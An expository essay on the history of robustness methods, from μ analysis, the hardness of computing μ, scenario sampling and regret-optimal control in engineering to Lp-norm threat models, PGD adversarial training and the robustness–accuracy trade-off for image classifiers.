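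The crude model has the same condition number at all frequencies. In the more detailed linear model of the LV-control study, the time constant is 194 minutes for changes in the product flows and 15 minutes for changes in circulation, and the condition number is about ten times lower at high frequencies. Skogestad and Morari tested their controllers in nonlinear simulations and still found the inverse of the crude model unacceptable with reflux and boilup. The controller that had reached a μ of 1.06 on the crude model did surprisingly well when the vessels at the top and bottom of the column held little liquid. It performed very poorly when they held more, because the error description didn't include that change and so the controller had no protection against it.

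That study covered only reflux and boilup. The figures of 0.95 and 4.1 come from the crude model, which also ignores the delay between a change in distillate and the resulting change in reflux.

Gjøsæter and Foss (1997) questioned how far the results extend. In *On the use of diagonal control versus decoupling for ill-conditioned processes*, they used a semi-realistic column model to argue that a blanket rule against inverting ill-conditioned plants is misleading. The column became a benchmark for a 1991 control conference, partly because the 1988 study had raised doubts about H∞ design for such plants. In *Two-Degree-of-Freedom Controller Design for an Ill-Conditioned Distillation Process Using μ-Synthesis*, Lundström, Skogestad and Doyle (1999) met all the benchmark's objectives with a μ design, although they first had to approximate those objectives as limits at each frequency.

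Skogestad (1997), in *Dynamics and Control of Distillation Columns*, reports that even simple columns can be unstable or have several steady states for the same inputs, which specialists had believed impossible. Analysis of this kind uses a linear model around one operating point, which cannot represent a jump to another steady state, however precisely the engineer describes the model's errors.

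## 1990–2026: limits of μ and the turn to probability and regret in control

Describing each error separately makes a robustness test more accurate but harder to compute. In the 1990s, researchers proved that no fast method is likely to calculate μ for every large problem, and they identified the errors for which its usual upper bound is exact. Others objected that even an exact μ doesn't account for how likely each error is. Some of them turned to random sampling, and control theorists later took up regret.

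### Why μ is hard to compute

In 1994 Braatz, Young, Doyle and Morari proved that computing μ is NP-hard when some or all of the errors are real numbers. Toker and Özbay proved the same for complex errors soon afterwards. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, such as planning the shortest round trip through a list of cities. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

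For complex errors, the upper bound from the best scaling D is quick to compute and exceeds μ by at most a factor proportional to the number of blocks. But Fu (1997) proved in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* that for real errors, no fast method can guarantee an estimate within a fixed factor of μ, however large that factor is, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly.

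Fu's proof starts from an NP-hard logic puzzle. The solver must set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list is true, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". Fu replaces each variable with a real error x and builds a polynomial that is zero only if every x is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. He then constructs a matrix M for which det(I − MΔ) equals this polynomial divided by a constant. If the puzzle has a solution, some error makes the determinant zero and μ is positive; otherwise μ is 0. A method that always estimated μ to within a factor of a million would have to return exactly 0 when μ is 0 and a positive number when it is positive, so it would also determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

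These results concern the hardest cases, and Fu thought researchers should keep looking for methods that do well on small and medium-sized problems. Young, Newlin and Doyle (1991) had already tried one, branch and bound, in *μ Analysis with Real Parametric Uncertainty*. The computer calculates an upper and a lower bound on μ for the whole box of allowed parameter values. If these don't settle whether μ is below 1, it cuts the box in half along one parameter and calculates new, usually tighter bounds for each half. It discards any piece that the upper bound shows to be safe and keeps cutting the rest, stopping if the lower bound reveals a destabilising error.

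The number of pieces can grow exponentially. Young and colleagues compared two versions of the method on 100 random problems of each size. The version with crude, quickly computed bounds often failed to finish within 1,000 steps, and its number of steps grew exponentially. The other version, which used much more computation for each bound and for choosing where to cut, finished every problem, and its number of steps grew slowly. Young and colleagues concluded that the method was practical for up to about 100 real parameters, though it would still take exponential time in the worst case. They tested it only on randomly generated systems.

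### Why real errors defeat the lower bound

A mass or a spring stiffness may differ from its nominal value, but the difference doesn't delay any signal, so the error is a real number. Suppose that one real error δ enters the equations at two points, and that M = [1, b; −b, 1]. Then

det(I − MΔ) = (1 − δ)² + b²δ².

If b is 0, the determinant is zero at δ = 1, so μ is 1. If b is 0.001, no real δ makes both squares zero, so μ is 0. A change of one part in a thousand in the model removes the only dangerous error. With complex errors, μ does not jump this way, because an error of size almost exactly 1 makes the determinant zero in both cases.

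The standard lower bound relies on a destabilising error U/λ, where U has the allowed structure and λ is an eigenvalue of MU. Any non-zero λ will do if the errors are complex, but if they are real, λ must be real too, and a tiny change in the matrix can leave it with no real eigenvalues. In the example, the eigenvalues of M are 1 + bj and 1 − bj, which are real only if b is 0. When the search of Young and colleagues fails to converge, it can keep the real errors it has reached and calculate how large the complex errors must be to destabilise the loop. This fallback can't be used when all the errors are real, because it works by adjusting the complex ones.

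One remedy is to add a small complex error to each real one. Young and colleagues found this reasonable because real systems always have unmodelled dynamics that shift the phase of signals. They also questioned whether a measure that can jump in this way is useful, given that every model is approximate.

Halton, Hayes and Iordanov (2005), in *Worst Case Analysis of a Simple MIMO Mass-Spring-Damper System*, show how confusing purely real problems can be. Their system has two masses joined by springs and dampers, with tolerances of 50% on the masses, 30% on the damping and 40% on the stiffness. A widely used MATLAB toolbox returned no lower bound. Its upper bound peaked at 0.92 on a grid of 300 frequencies, which suggested the system was stable. On a finer grid the peak was 1.13, and Halton and colleagues concluded that the system was not robustly stable.

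But an upper bound above 1 doesn't prove that a destabilising error exists, and this system has none. Masses joined by springs and dampers lose energy as they move if every mass, stiffness and damping coefficient is positive, as they all are within the tolerances. The system could become unstable only if the errors reached twice their tolerances, at which point a mass could fall to zero. So μ is at most 0.5, less than half the upper bound. The coarse grid correctly indicated that the system was stable only because it missed the peak.

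### The errors for which the upper bound is exact

An upper bound that exceeds μ is conservative for the errors that define μ, which do not change over time. Shamma (1994), in *Robust stability with time-varying structured uncertainty*, considered errors that may change while the system is running. He proved that the loop is stable for all such errors only if it passes the scaled small-gain test with a single D for all frequencies. The test was already known to be sufficient, so it is exact for these errors, for any number of blocks. Megretski and Treil published a similar result in 1993, and Meinsma, Iwasaki and Fu (2000), in *When Is (D,G)-Scaling Both Necessary and Sufficient*, credit both. Poolla and Tikku (1995), in *Robust Performance against Time-Varying Structured Perturbations*, showed that the less demanding test, which allows a different D at each frequency, is exact for errors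 that vary arbitrarily slowly.

A loop with Packard and Doyle's four-block matrix at its peak tolerates constant errors of size up to 1.15, but if the errors can drift, however slowly, it is only sure to tolerate sizes below 1, the limit given by the upper bound. Roughly speaking, a constant block must return its part of the signal at full strength on every trip around the loop to sustain an oscillation, while a block that changes over time can return too little for a while and more later, so only the long-run average has to balance.

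Whether a test is conservative therefore depends on which errors can occur. The upper bound may be exactly right for an actuator whose strength changes as it warms up, but too strict for a machine part whose mass never changes. Even for drifting errors, the theorems prove only that some drift of the permitted size is harmful, not that a real component would ever drift that way.

For real errors, Fan, Tits and Doyle tightened the upper bound on μ with an extra scale, G, which uses the fact that real errors cannot shift the phase of a signal. Meinsma and colleagues proved that this bound is also exact for certain time-varying errors. Paganini's *Robust Stability Under Mixed Time Varying, Time Invariant and Parametric Uncertainty* gives an exact condition for loops that contain all three kinds of error. Checking that condition means solving a larger μ problem, so the difficulty of computing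 μ remains.

Paganini also helped make the treatment of noise in robust control less conservative. Doyle reported in 1996 that Paganini had found a way to describe white noise as a set of typical signals, which spread their energy over many frequencies instead of concentrating it at the worst one. Engineers could then calculate the response to ordinary noise for the worst of the possible plants, but they still judged the design by that plant, however unlikely it was.

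### Sampling the uncertainty set

If ten errors vary independently and uniformly between their limits, the chance that all ten fall within the top 5% of their ranges is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. A loop that is unstable only for combinations in that range still fails an exact μ test.

In 1991 Robert Stengel and Laura Ray proposed measuring the probability of instability instead. The engineer assigns a probability distribution to the uncertain parameters, simulates many plants drawn at random from it, and counts how many are unstable. Roberto Tempo, Giuseppe Calafiore and Fabrizio Dabbene later wrote a book on randomised methods of this kind.

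The number of samples needed is surprisingly small. If at least a fraction ε of the plants are unstable, the chance that N random plants are all stable is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. To reduce this chance to β, the engineer needs

N = ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

With ε = 1% and β = one in a million, N is 1,375. If 1,375 random plants are all stable, the engineer can be almost certain that fewer than 1% of plants are unstable. N is the same whether the plant has two uncertain parameters or two hundred. Sampling avoids the exponential growth of branch and bound because it solves an easier problem, estimating how common the bad cases are, and it can easily miss a rare one.

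Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, used sampling to choose a design as well as to check one. A worst-case design problem has one constraint for each plant in the uncertainty set, which usually contains infinitely many. The scenario approach draws N plants at random, keeps only their constraints, and finds the best design that satisfies them. The method requires the problem to be convex in the design variables, so it doesn't apply directly to the joint search for a controller and a scale D.

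Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give the sample size as

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d),

where d is the number of design variables. The resulting design then violates the constraints for at most a fraction ε of the plants, except with probability β. The number of uncertain parameters doesn't appear in this formula either. In a convex problem with d variables, at most d of the sampled constraints actually determine the solution, so the design can be fitted too closely to only a few of the samples.

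In their example, a compensator measures a random disturbance and tries to cancel its effect on the plant's output. The plant has four uncertain coefficients. The compensator has two adjustable gains, and the limit on the output's variance is a third design variable, so d = 3. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰,

N ≥ 200 × (23.03 + 3), which gives 5,206 samples.

With the best pair of gains, the largest variance among the sampled plants was 1.16. The engineer can therefore be practically certain that the variance is at most 1.16 for 99% of the plants. This protection reduces performance on the nominal plant, where the published gains leave a variance of about 0.12 and a compensator designed for that plant alone would leave none.

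Increasing the confidence takes few extra samples, and even a β of 10⁻²⁰ requires only 9,811 in total. Reducing ε takes many more, because N grows in proportion to 1/ε. A violation rate of one in a million would require about 52 million samples. Later work, including *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013), improved the bounds on sample size. The design is still a worst-case design for the sampled plants, so a few extreme plants can determine it.

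### Whether worst-case design carries more risk

Chen and colleagues argued that worst-case design accepts a risk of failure, as probabilistic design does, but leaves it unmeasured. This answers the possible objection that a probabilistic method accepts failures that worst-case design rules out. They proved that, for a broad class of plants and controllers, a controller that stabilises every plant in a bounded set must fail for some parameter values outside it, whatever the size of the set. The risk is the product of two probabilities that a worst-case designer does not consider: that the parameters leave the set, and that the controller then fails.

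They also give a more extreme example than the one described earlier. Controller A stabilises every plant in a box that covers 99% of cases, while controller B fails on 0.44% of the box's area. But if the two uncertain parameters follow the assumed bell curves, A fails 0.62% of the time, about 22,000 times as often as B.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the parameters follow bell curves. A fails once one parameter reaches 40, just outside the box, which ends at 39. Within the box, B fails only if the other parameter is at least 4.6 standard deviations below its mean, which almost never happens under a bell curve. If the parameters were instead spread evenly over the box and never left it, A would never fail and B would fail about once in 230 cases. The ranking of the two controllers therefore depends on the distribution, and an engineer with limited data might find it hard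 to rule out either distribution.

A probability of failure is therefore only as accurate as the distribution assumed, especially in the tails, where data are scarcest. In the 1990s, Barmish and Lagoa partly addressed this by showing that, for some problems, the uniform distribution gives the lowest probability of success among all distributions that are symmetric and never become denser away from the centre. An engineer who accepts those two conditions can use the uniform distribution as a cautious choice, but must still set its limits. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (2007) recommends comparing controllers by how their reliability changes as the limits widen, because the controller with the larger guaranteed margin may not be the more reliable.

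*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), an application of the scenario approach, describes the sample-size bound as "distribution-free". The bound holds for any distribution, even one the engineer has no formula for, but the samples must be independent and come from the distribution the system will face. Recorded data can meet these requirements if future conditions resemble past ones. Campi and colleagues note that engineers sometimes use the probabilities only to express how much different cases matter, in which case an ε of 1% is not a failure rate.

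Worst-case design needs less information than probabilistic design because it requires only limits on the errors, not their distribution. If the engineer has good reason to trust those limits and a failure would be catastrophic, a guarantee for every case within them is worth more than an estimate based on a guessed distribution. The guarantee is weaker when the limits are also guesses, because the actual errors may exceed them.

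### Regret against a controller that knows the future

Control theorists who wanted to avoid both probabilities and the pessimism of H∞ design changed the criterion to regret. Sabag, Lale and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Optimal LQR Control*, took the idea from online learning, where researchers often compare an algorithm with the best choice in hindsight. They use the same subtraction as Savage's rule. The uncertain "state of the world" is the whole sequence of disturbances w, and the cost is the sum of squared deviations and squared control effort, as in LQG.

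The benchmark K₀ is a clairvoyant controller that knows all future disturbances. Nobody could build it, but its cost is easy to calculate, and no other controller has a lower cost for any disturbance sequence. The two design problems are

H∞: min over K of [ max over w of cost(K, w) ]

Regret: min over K of [ max over w of (cost(K, w) − cost(K₀, w)) ],

where K may use only past disturbances and w may be any sequence with a total energy of at most 1. A disturbance that is expensive for every controller can determine the whole H∞ design, but in regret-optimal design it counts only to the extent that foresight would have reduced its cost.

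An invented example with two disturbances of equal energy shows the difference. *Optimal Competitive-Ratio Control* adds another criterion, which divides by the clairvoyant cost instead of subtracting it:

| Controller | Cost, rough disturbance | Cost, mild disturbance | Largest cost | Largest regret | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant | 9 | 1 | – | – | – |
| A | 10 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
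| B | 11 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 13 | 1.5 | 13 | 4 | 1.5 |

H∞ design selects A, although A performs badly when the disturbance is mild. Regret selects B, which has a slightly higher cost in the rough case and a much lower cost in the mild one. The ratio selects C, because an extra cost of 4 is a small proportion of 9. *Optimal Competitive-Ratio Control* (2022) points out that regret-optimal control may also have a higher cost for disturbances for which even the clairvoyant controller's cost is high. An engineer whose main concern is surviving the rough disturbance may still prefer A.

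Chernoff's objection to minimax regret doesn't apply here. The clairvoyant controller already does at least as well as every possible controller, so adding another candidate can't change the regret of the existing ones.

The optimal controller is also fairly simple. *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments* (2020) had derived such a controller from the solution of an H∞ problem. Sabag and colleagues found an explicit formula for the smallest possible regret, whereas H∞ design usually has to search for its optimum by testing trial values. Their controller adds a correction based on past disturbances to the ordinary controller that minimises average cost. They proved that no nonlinear controller has a smaller maximum regret.

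They compared it with two standard designs on models of an aircraft, a helicopter and a chemical reactor. The H2 controller minimises the average cost under random noise, and the H∞ controller minimises the worst-case cost. The table gives average costs as multiples of the H2 controller's, and worst-case costs as multiples of the H∞ controller's:

| Plant | Average cost, regret-optimal | Average cost, H∞ | Worst-case cost, regret-optimal | Worst-case cost, H2 |
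|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1.17 | 88 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| Helicopter | 66 | 120 | 1.23 | 2.4 |
| Reactor | 13 | 17 | 1.22 | 3.3 |

For the aircraft, the regret-optimal controller is close to the best on both measures, while the H∞ controller's average cost is very high. The figures that Sabag and colleagues give for the other two plants don't support their claim that this closeness is typical. For the helicopter, the regret-optimal controller's average cost is lower than the H∞ controller's but still 66 times the lowest achievable.

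The helicopter figures also suggest why. The regret-optimal controller's cost exceeds the clairvoyant controller's by 71.5 on average and by about 72.3 at most, so its regret is near the maximum almost everywhere. Hodges and Lehmann's minimax estimate has the same fault. Reducing regret elsewhere, even where this would be easy, does not improve a rule's score when only the largest regret counts.

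Sabag and colleagues simulated a Boeing 747 and found that the best controller depended on the disturbance. The H2 controller did best under pure random noise, the regret-optimal controller did best when they added a small constant disturbance, and the H∞ controller did best when they doubled the constant part's power. The regret-optimal controller was close to the best in the other two cases, which makes it attractive to an engineer who can't predict the kind of disturbance.

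All these calculations assume an exact model of the plant. The regret criterion makes the design less pessimistic about disturbances, but it gives no guarantee against modeling errors in actuators or masses, or against neglected dynamics. An engineer would still need μ or a similar test to check that the finished loop is robust to them.

### Later versions and the choice of benchmark

Polatov and Sabag (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems*, extended the method to systems that move between a finite number of states. Their benchmark sees only a few steps ahead. In one example, a shop orders stock before it knows the demand, and demand switches at random between a low and a high average level. These are the reported costs of three ordering policies:

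| Policy | Low level = 4 | Low level = 8 | Low level = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 57.5 | 51.4 | 72.2 |
| Lowest expected cost if average demand is 5 | 19.0 | 45.2 | 113.0 |
| Regret, benchmark sees two steps ahead | 39.9 | 38.5 | 82.0 |

The regret policy is the cheapest only in the middle column. At the lowest demand it costs twice as much as the policy built on a roughly correct forecast, and at the highest demand the worst-case policy is cheaper. But the regret policy never does as badly as the forecast-based policy does when the forecast is far too low. It also needs much more computation, because it has to track the shop's stock, the benchmark's stock and recent demand. With 40 stock levels and 24 levels of demand, a two-step benchmark requires 921,600 combined states, compared with 40 for the other policies.

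*Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) combines regret with partial knowledge of probabilities by minimising the largest expected regret over a set of possible distributions. The engineer doesn't have to trust one exact distribution, as Chen and colleagues' comparison requires, or treat every disturbance sequence as equally important. But the engineer has to choose the set, and if it is too large, the design can become pessimistic again.

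The designer also chooses the benchmark. *Distributional Robustness in Output Feedback Regret-Optimal Control* (2025) considers controllers that receive only noisy measurements, and lists several benchmarks from earlier work. One is a controller that is given the disturbances' probability distribution but not the disturbances themselves. A controller with low regret against that benchmark may have high regret against a clairvoyant one. *Regret of $H_\infty$ Preview Controllers* (2026) gives the real controller a preview of future disturbances, and finds that the controller's smallest possible regret against the clairvoyant benchmark approaches zero as the preview gets longer. Part of the regret in these designs therefore comes from missing information, and an engineer may be able to reduce it with a sensor that detects disturbances earlier.

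## 2013–2018: the Lp ball becomes the standard threat model

While some control theorists were looking for alternatives to norm balls, machine-learning researchers were starting to use them to describe a newly discovered weakness in neural networks that classify images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered images that a network had classified correctly. People could hardly see the changes, but the network now misclassified the images. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

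### How small changes mislead a network

A computer stores an image as a vector x with one number for each pixel, or three if the image is in colour. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, that made the network assign the image to a chosen wrong class. They succeeded with every image they tried on every network they studied. Random changes did much less harm. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel reduced one classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

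Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that many tiny changes add up when they all push the network's output the same way. They calculated how the loss (a measure of how wrong the network's answer is) responds to each pixel, then moved every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss. A simple classifier that separates 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25. A network they trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered digits had an error rate of 17.9% on altered digits, compared with 89.4% for a similar network without this training.

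### The adversarial training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a general worst-case problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's parameters, x an image, y its correct label, L the loss and δ the attacker's change. The set S, the core of the threat model, contains every change the attacker may make. Mądry and colleagues used an L∞ ball, which lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. They trace problems of this type back to Wald, but their maximum is inside an average, unlike in Wald's rule. Training therefore accounts for the worst change to each image, but one image that nobody could protect does not determine the whole design.

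Training alternates between the two parts of the problem. The attack, called projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point in the ball and moves each pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss. If a pixel is then more than ε from its original value, the attack returns it to the limit. After several steps, the training algorithm adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered image.

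PGD may miss the true maximum because the loss has many local maxima within the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it nearly always reached about the same loss. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better, though they could not rule out a few isolated, higher maxima.

Their network for handwritten digits classified 89.3% of test images correctly under the strongest attack they tried, with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, the figure was 45.8% with ε = 8/255, or about 0.03. Very small networks trained this way gave the same answer for every image. This resembles Lehtomaki's extreme case, in which the most robust control system for a stable plant has no feedback.

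### Why researchers chose norm balls

Worst-case training needs a correct label for every altered image, and asking people to label them all would be impractical. Goodfellow and colleagues justified copying the original image's label by pointing to the limited precision of digital images. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so there is no good reason for a classifier to respond to one. This argument does not cover a radius of 8/255, for which researchers rely on the judgement that people would still see the same object. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard radii as chosen so that the true label should stay the same.

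The L∞ norm is better suited to copying labels than some other norms. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) shows a handwritten 7 and 9 that are only 3.21 apart in the L2 norm. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 usually leaves it readable but moves it 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 in the same norm. An L2 ball large enough to include such changes to the 7 therefore also includes the 9. In the L∞ norm, the change measures only 0.3, while the two digits are 0.996 apart. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) nevertheless calls the L∞ norm a "reasonable but arbitrary choice", since people also notice how many pixels have changed.

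Norm balls are also convenient because an attack can easily return a point to the ball. For an L∞ ball, it limits the change to each pixel separately, and for an L2 ball, it shortens the whole change to the permitted length. PGD depends on this being easy, though Mądry and colleagues do not give that as a reason for their choice. Nobody has a comparable formula for the set of all pictures that people would recognise as the same dog.

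A fixed norm and radius also let researchers compare networks by robust accuracy, the share of test images a network classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without a stated threat model, claims about a defence are often either impossible to test or trivially false. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counted well over fifty papers that followed essentially the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it by at most ε in some Lp norm. RobustBench later ranked more than 120 models, with radii for CIFAR-10 of 8/255 in the L∞ norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm.

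*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that the ranking of two models at one radius may not hold at a slightly larger or smaller one. It reports that 12 of 22 recent conference papers gave results for only one radius, and it recommends plotting accuracy against the radius. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses the same kind of curve and still measures the size of a change with Lp norms.

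### Early doubts

Goodfellow also co-wrote Gilmer and colleagues' critique. According to it, he and his 2014 co-authors had intended Lp attacks as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and had hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Many later papers presented these attacks as a security problem, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system that someone would want to attack with changes too small to notice. They found no convincing case, because attackers had easier options. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can evade detection by cropping the picture, which viewers tolerate, and someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

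They also objected that an attacker can submit ordinary images until the network gets one wrong. In their view, a defence that causes more errors on ordinary images should be assumed to make a system less secure. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point. An attacker cares whether an error is easy to find and repeat, and such errors may make up a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. He thought it too optimistic to assume that no attacker is ever present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. In his example, a network trained with a variant of adversarial training was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

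Researchers also questioned whether Lp norms match human perception. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that two images can look alike and still be far apart in these norms. They measured two photographs that other researchers had slightly rotated or shifted to fool a network. Each differed from its original by at least 0.87 in the L∞ norm, where the maximum is 1.

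They also tested whether images that are close in a norm always look alike. In online studies with 399 participants, some people labelled original images, and others labelled versions altered to mislead both people and a network. (The L0 "norm" counts the pixels that differ.)

| Norm | Size of change | Correct labels, original images | Correct labels, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | About 4.5% of pixels | 95% | 3% |
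| L2 | 6 | 93% | 57% |
| L∞ | 0.1 | 91% | 36% |

A ball can therefore contain images whose correct label has changed, and adversarial training would then teach the network the wrong answer. But the L∞ radius in this study is about three times the 8/255 that became standard for the same photographs, and the L2 radius is twelve times the standard 0.5. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller changes might not fool people. Their study is a good reason not to enlarge the standard balls, but it doesn't show that those balls already contain images whose correct label has changed. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) extended the question to every value of p and found that none fits human perception.

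### Why the ball is unstructured

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) argues that an Lp norm treats all pixels the same, although some matter more than others. The norm also doesn't account for which pixels change together, just as a norm bound on a plant's error doesn't account for which components the error can connect.

A linear classifier shows how much this can matter. It multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results to get a score w·x, and chooses a class according to whether the score is above a threshold. A change δ in the image changes the score by w·δ. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the worst case for an L∞ ball of radius ε. The attacker moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the score changes by

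ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

We can extend the calculation to a structured set. Suppose the image can change only by combinations of a few fixed patterns, such as a uniform change in brightness or a shadow on one side. Let the columns of a matrix B hold these patterns and let z hold the amount of each, so that δ = Bz. The change in the score is then

w·Bz = (Bᵀw)·z.

The individual weights no longer matter, only how strongly each pattern as a whole affects the score.

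Suppose a linear classifier takes 100 pixels as input, half with a weight of +1 and half with a weight of −1. The L∞ ball of radius ε allows the score to change by up to 100ε. A uniform brightness shift adds the same amount to every pixel, so the positive and negative contributions cancel and the score stays the same, however large the shift. If the score starts 50ε above the threshold, the classifier fails the test on the ball, but no uniform brightness shift can change its decision.

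The larger set also affects training. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that adversarial training of a linear classifier subtracts the full worst-case change from its safety margin. Training on the ball therefore penalises every weight, even those whose effects would cancel under any change that can actually occur. A conservative test can thus produce a pessimistic design, as it can in control.

Goodfellow and colleagues noticed a related problem in a cruder method, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights directly. When a classifier has several outputs, this penalty is calculated as if an attacker could push each output independently, although usually no single change to the image is the worst case for all of them. On handwritten digits, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but even a penalty coefficient of 0.0025 was too large and kept the network's error on its own training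 images above 5%.

Deep networks are not linear, so the example proves only that the two sets can give very different results. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in regions where the network follows different linear formulas. The line between the two images also crossed more of these regions than a line in a random direction, which contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples in deep networks.

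### How far the comparison with control holds

Researchers have linked adversarial training to control theory before. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) treats each layer of a network as one time step of a dynamical system. The attacker disturbs the starting state, the image, and training becomes a special case of H∞ control. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the idea of adversarial training to design controllers for disturbances that are partly random and partly worst-case. Applying the distinction between structured and unstructured uncertainty to Lp balls is a further inference that holds only in part.

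It fails for an attacker who can write any value into any pixel, for example by uploading a file. Carlini and colleagues note that research on adversarial examples often assumes this kind of access without saying so. Such an attacker can make any change in the ball and, if clever, will look for the worst one. Plant errors involve no such search. If random noise moved each of the 100 pixels up or down by ε, the score would typically change by about 10ε, and fewer than one try in three million would lower it by 50ε or more. A designer could reasonably ignore that case when worried about noise, but not when worried about uploaded files.

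The comparison works better when something limits how the input can change. Light, dirt and camera angle affect many pixels together, and a malicious program must still run after its author has disguised it. In these cases the Lp ball includes changes that cannot occur, just as an unstructured uncertainty model of the distillation column includes cross-effects between independent actuators.

Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness within an Lp ball does not guarantee robustness to realistic attacks, but they think a network that fails within the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. This inference is plausible if a realistic attacker can make every change in the ball, but it does not follow if the real changes are structured, as the brightness example shows.

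A control engineer's ball covers every error the plant can have, but a small Lp ball does not cover every harmless-looking change to an image. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting most images by one pixel changes them by a large amount in any Lp norm. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks trained on L∞ balls remain vulnerable to small rotations, and to stickers and other attacks that are hard to describe mathematically.

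Networks also have no counterpart of the exact μ theorem, or of the upper and lower bounds that usually come close to μ for complex errors. According to Croce and colleagues, computing exact robust accuracy for an Lp ball is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, which is too high if the attack misses a harmful change. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that proved weaker than first reported. Methods that prove a lower bound often underestimate robustness considerably.

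An early bound of this kind closely resembles the small-gain test. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the maximum singular value of each layer's weights and noted that the product of these values limits how much the network can amplify a change to its input. They called this measure "conservative" and explained that a large value does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out. For the eight layers of one well-known network, their figures multiply to about 790,000, far too large to guarantee anything useful.

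An Lp ball can therefore be too large and too small at the same time. For a camera beside a road, a ball of radius 8/255 includes many pixel patterns that no change in the weather or lighting would produce, but it leaves out the effect of turning the camera slightly. A network may fail the test because of a pattern that never occurs, or pass it and then fail when the camera moves. Enlarging the ball does not help. The L∞ radius would have to be at least 0.87 to cover the rotated and shifted photographs that Sharif and colleagues measured, but Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

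## 2018–2026: what training on the whole Lp ball costs

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, trained the same network design in two ways on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Its clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images it classified correctly) was 95.29% after ordinary training and 85.49% after adversarial training on an L∞ ball. The loss could come from an uncertainty set that is too large, as a control engineer might suspect, or from too little data, too small a network or a poor training method, and the evidence points to a mixture.

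### A conflict built into the data

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. In their constructed example, each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features. Each weak feature is a small number η times the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the average of the weak features has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so a classifier does better with that average than with the strong feature.

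An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 hardly affects the strong feature, but can move the weak features' average from about 0.03 to about −0.03, so that it indicates the wrong label. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy is vulnerable to this attack. It errs on only 1% of inputs, but the strong feature is wrong on 5%, so when the strong and weak features disagree, the classifier must follow the weak ones at least four times in five. The attacker can create such a disagreement whenever the strong feature is right, so robust accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

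More data would not remove this conflict. Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar on real images, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially for handwritten digits, and reduced it when they were plentiful.

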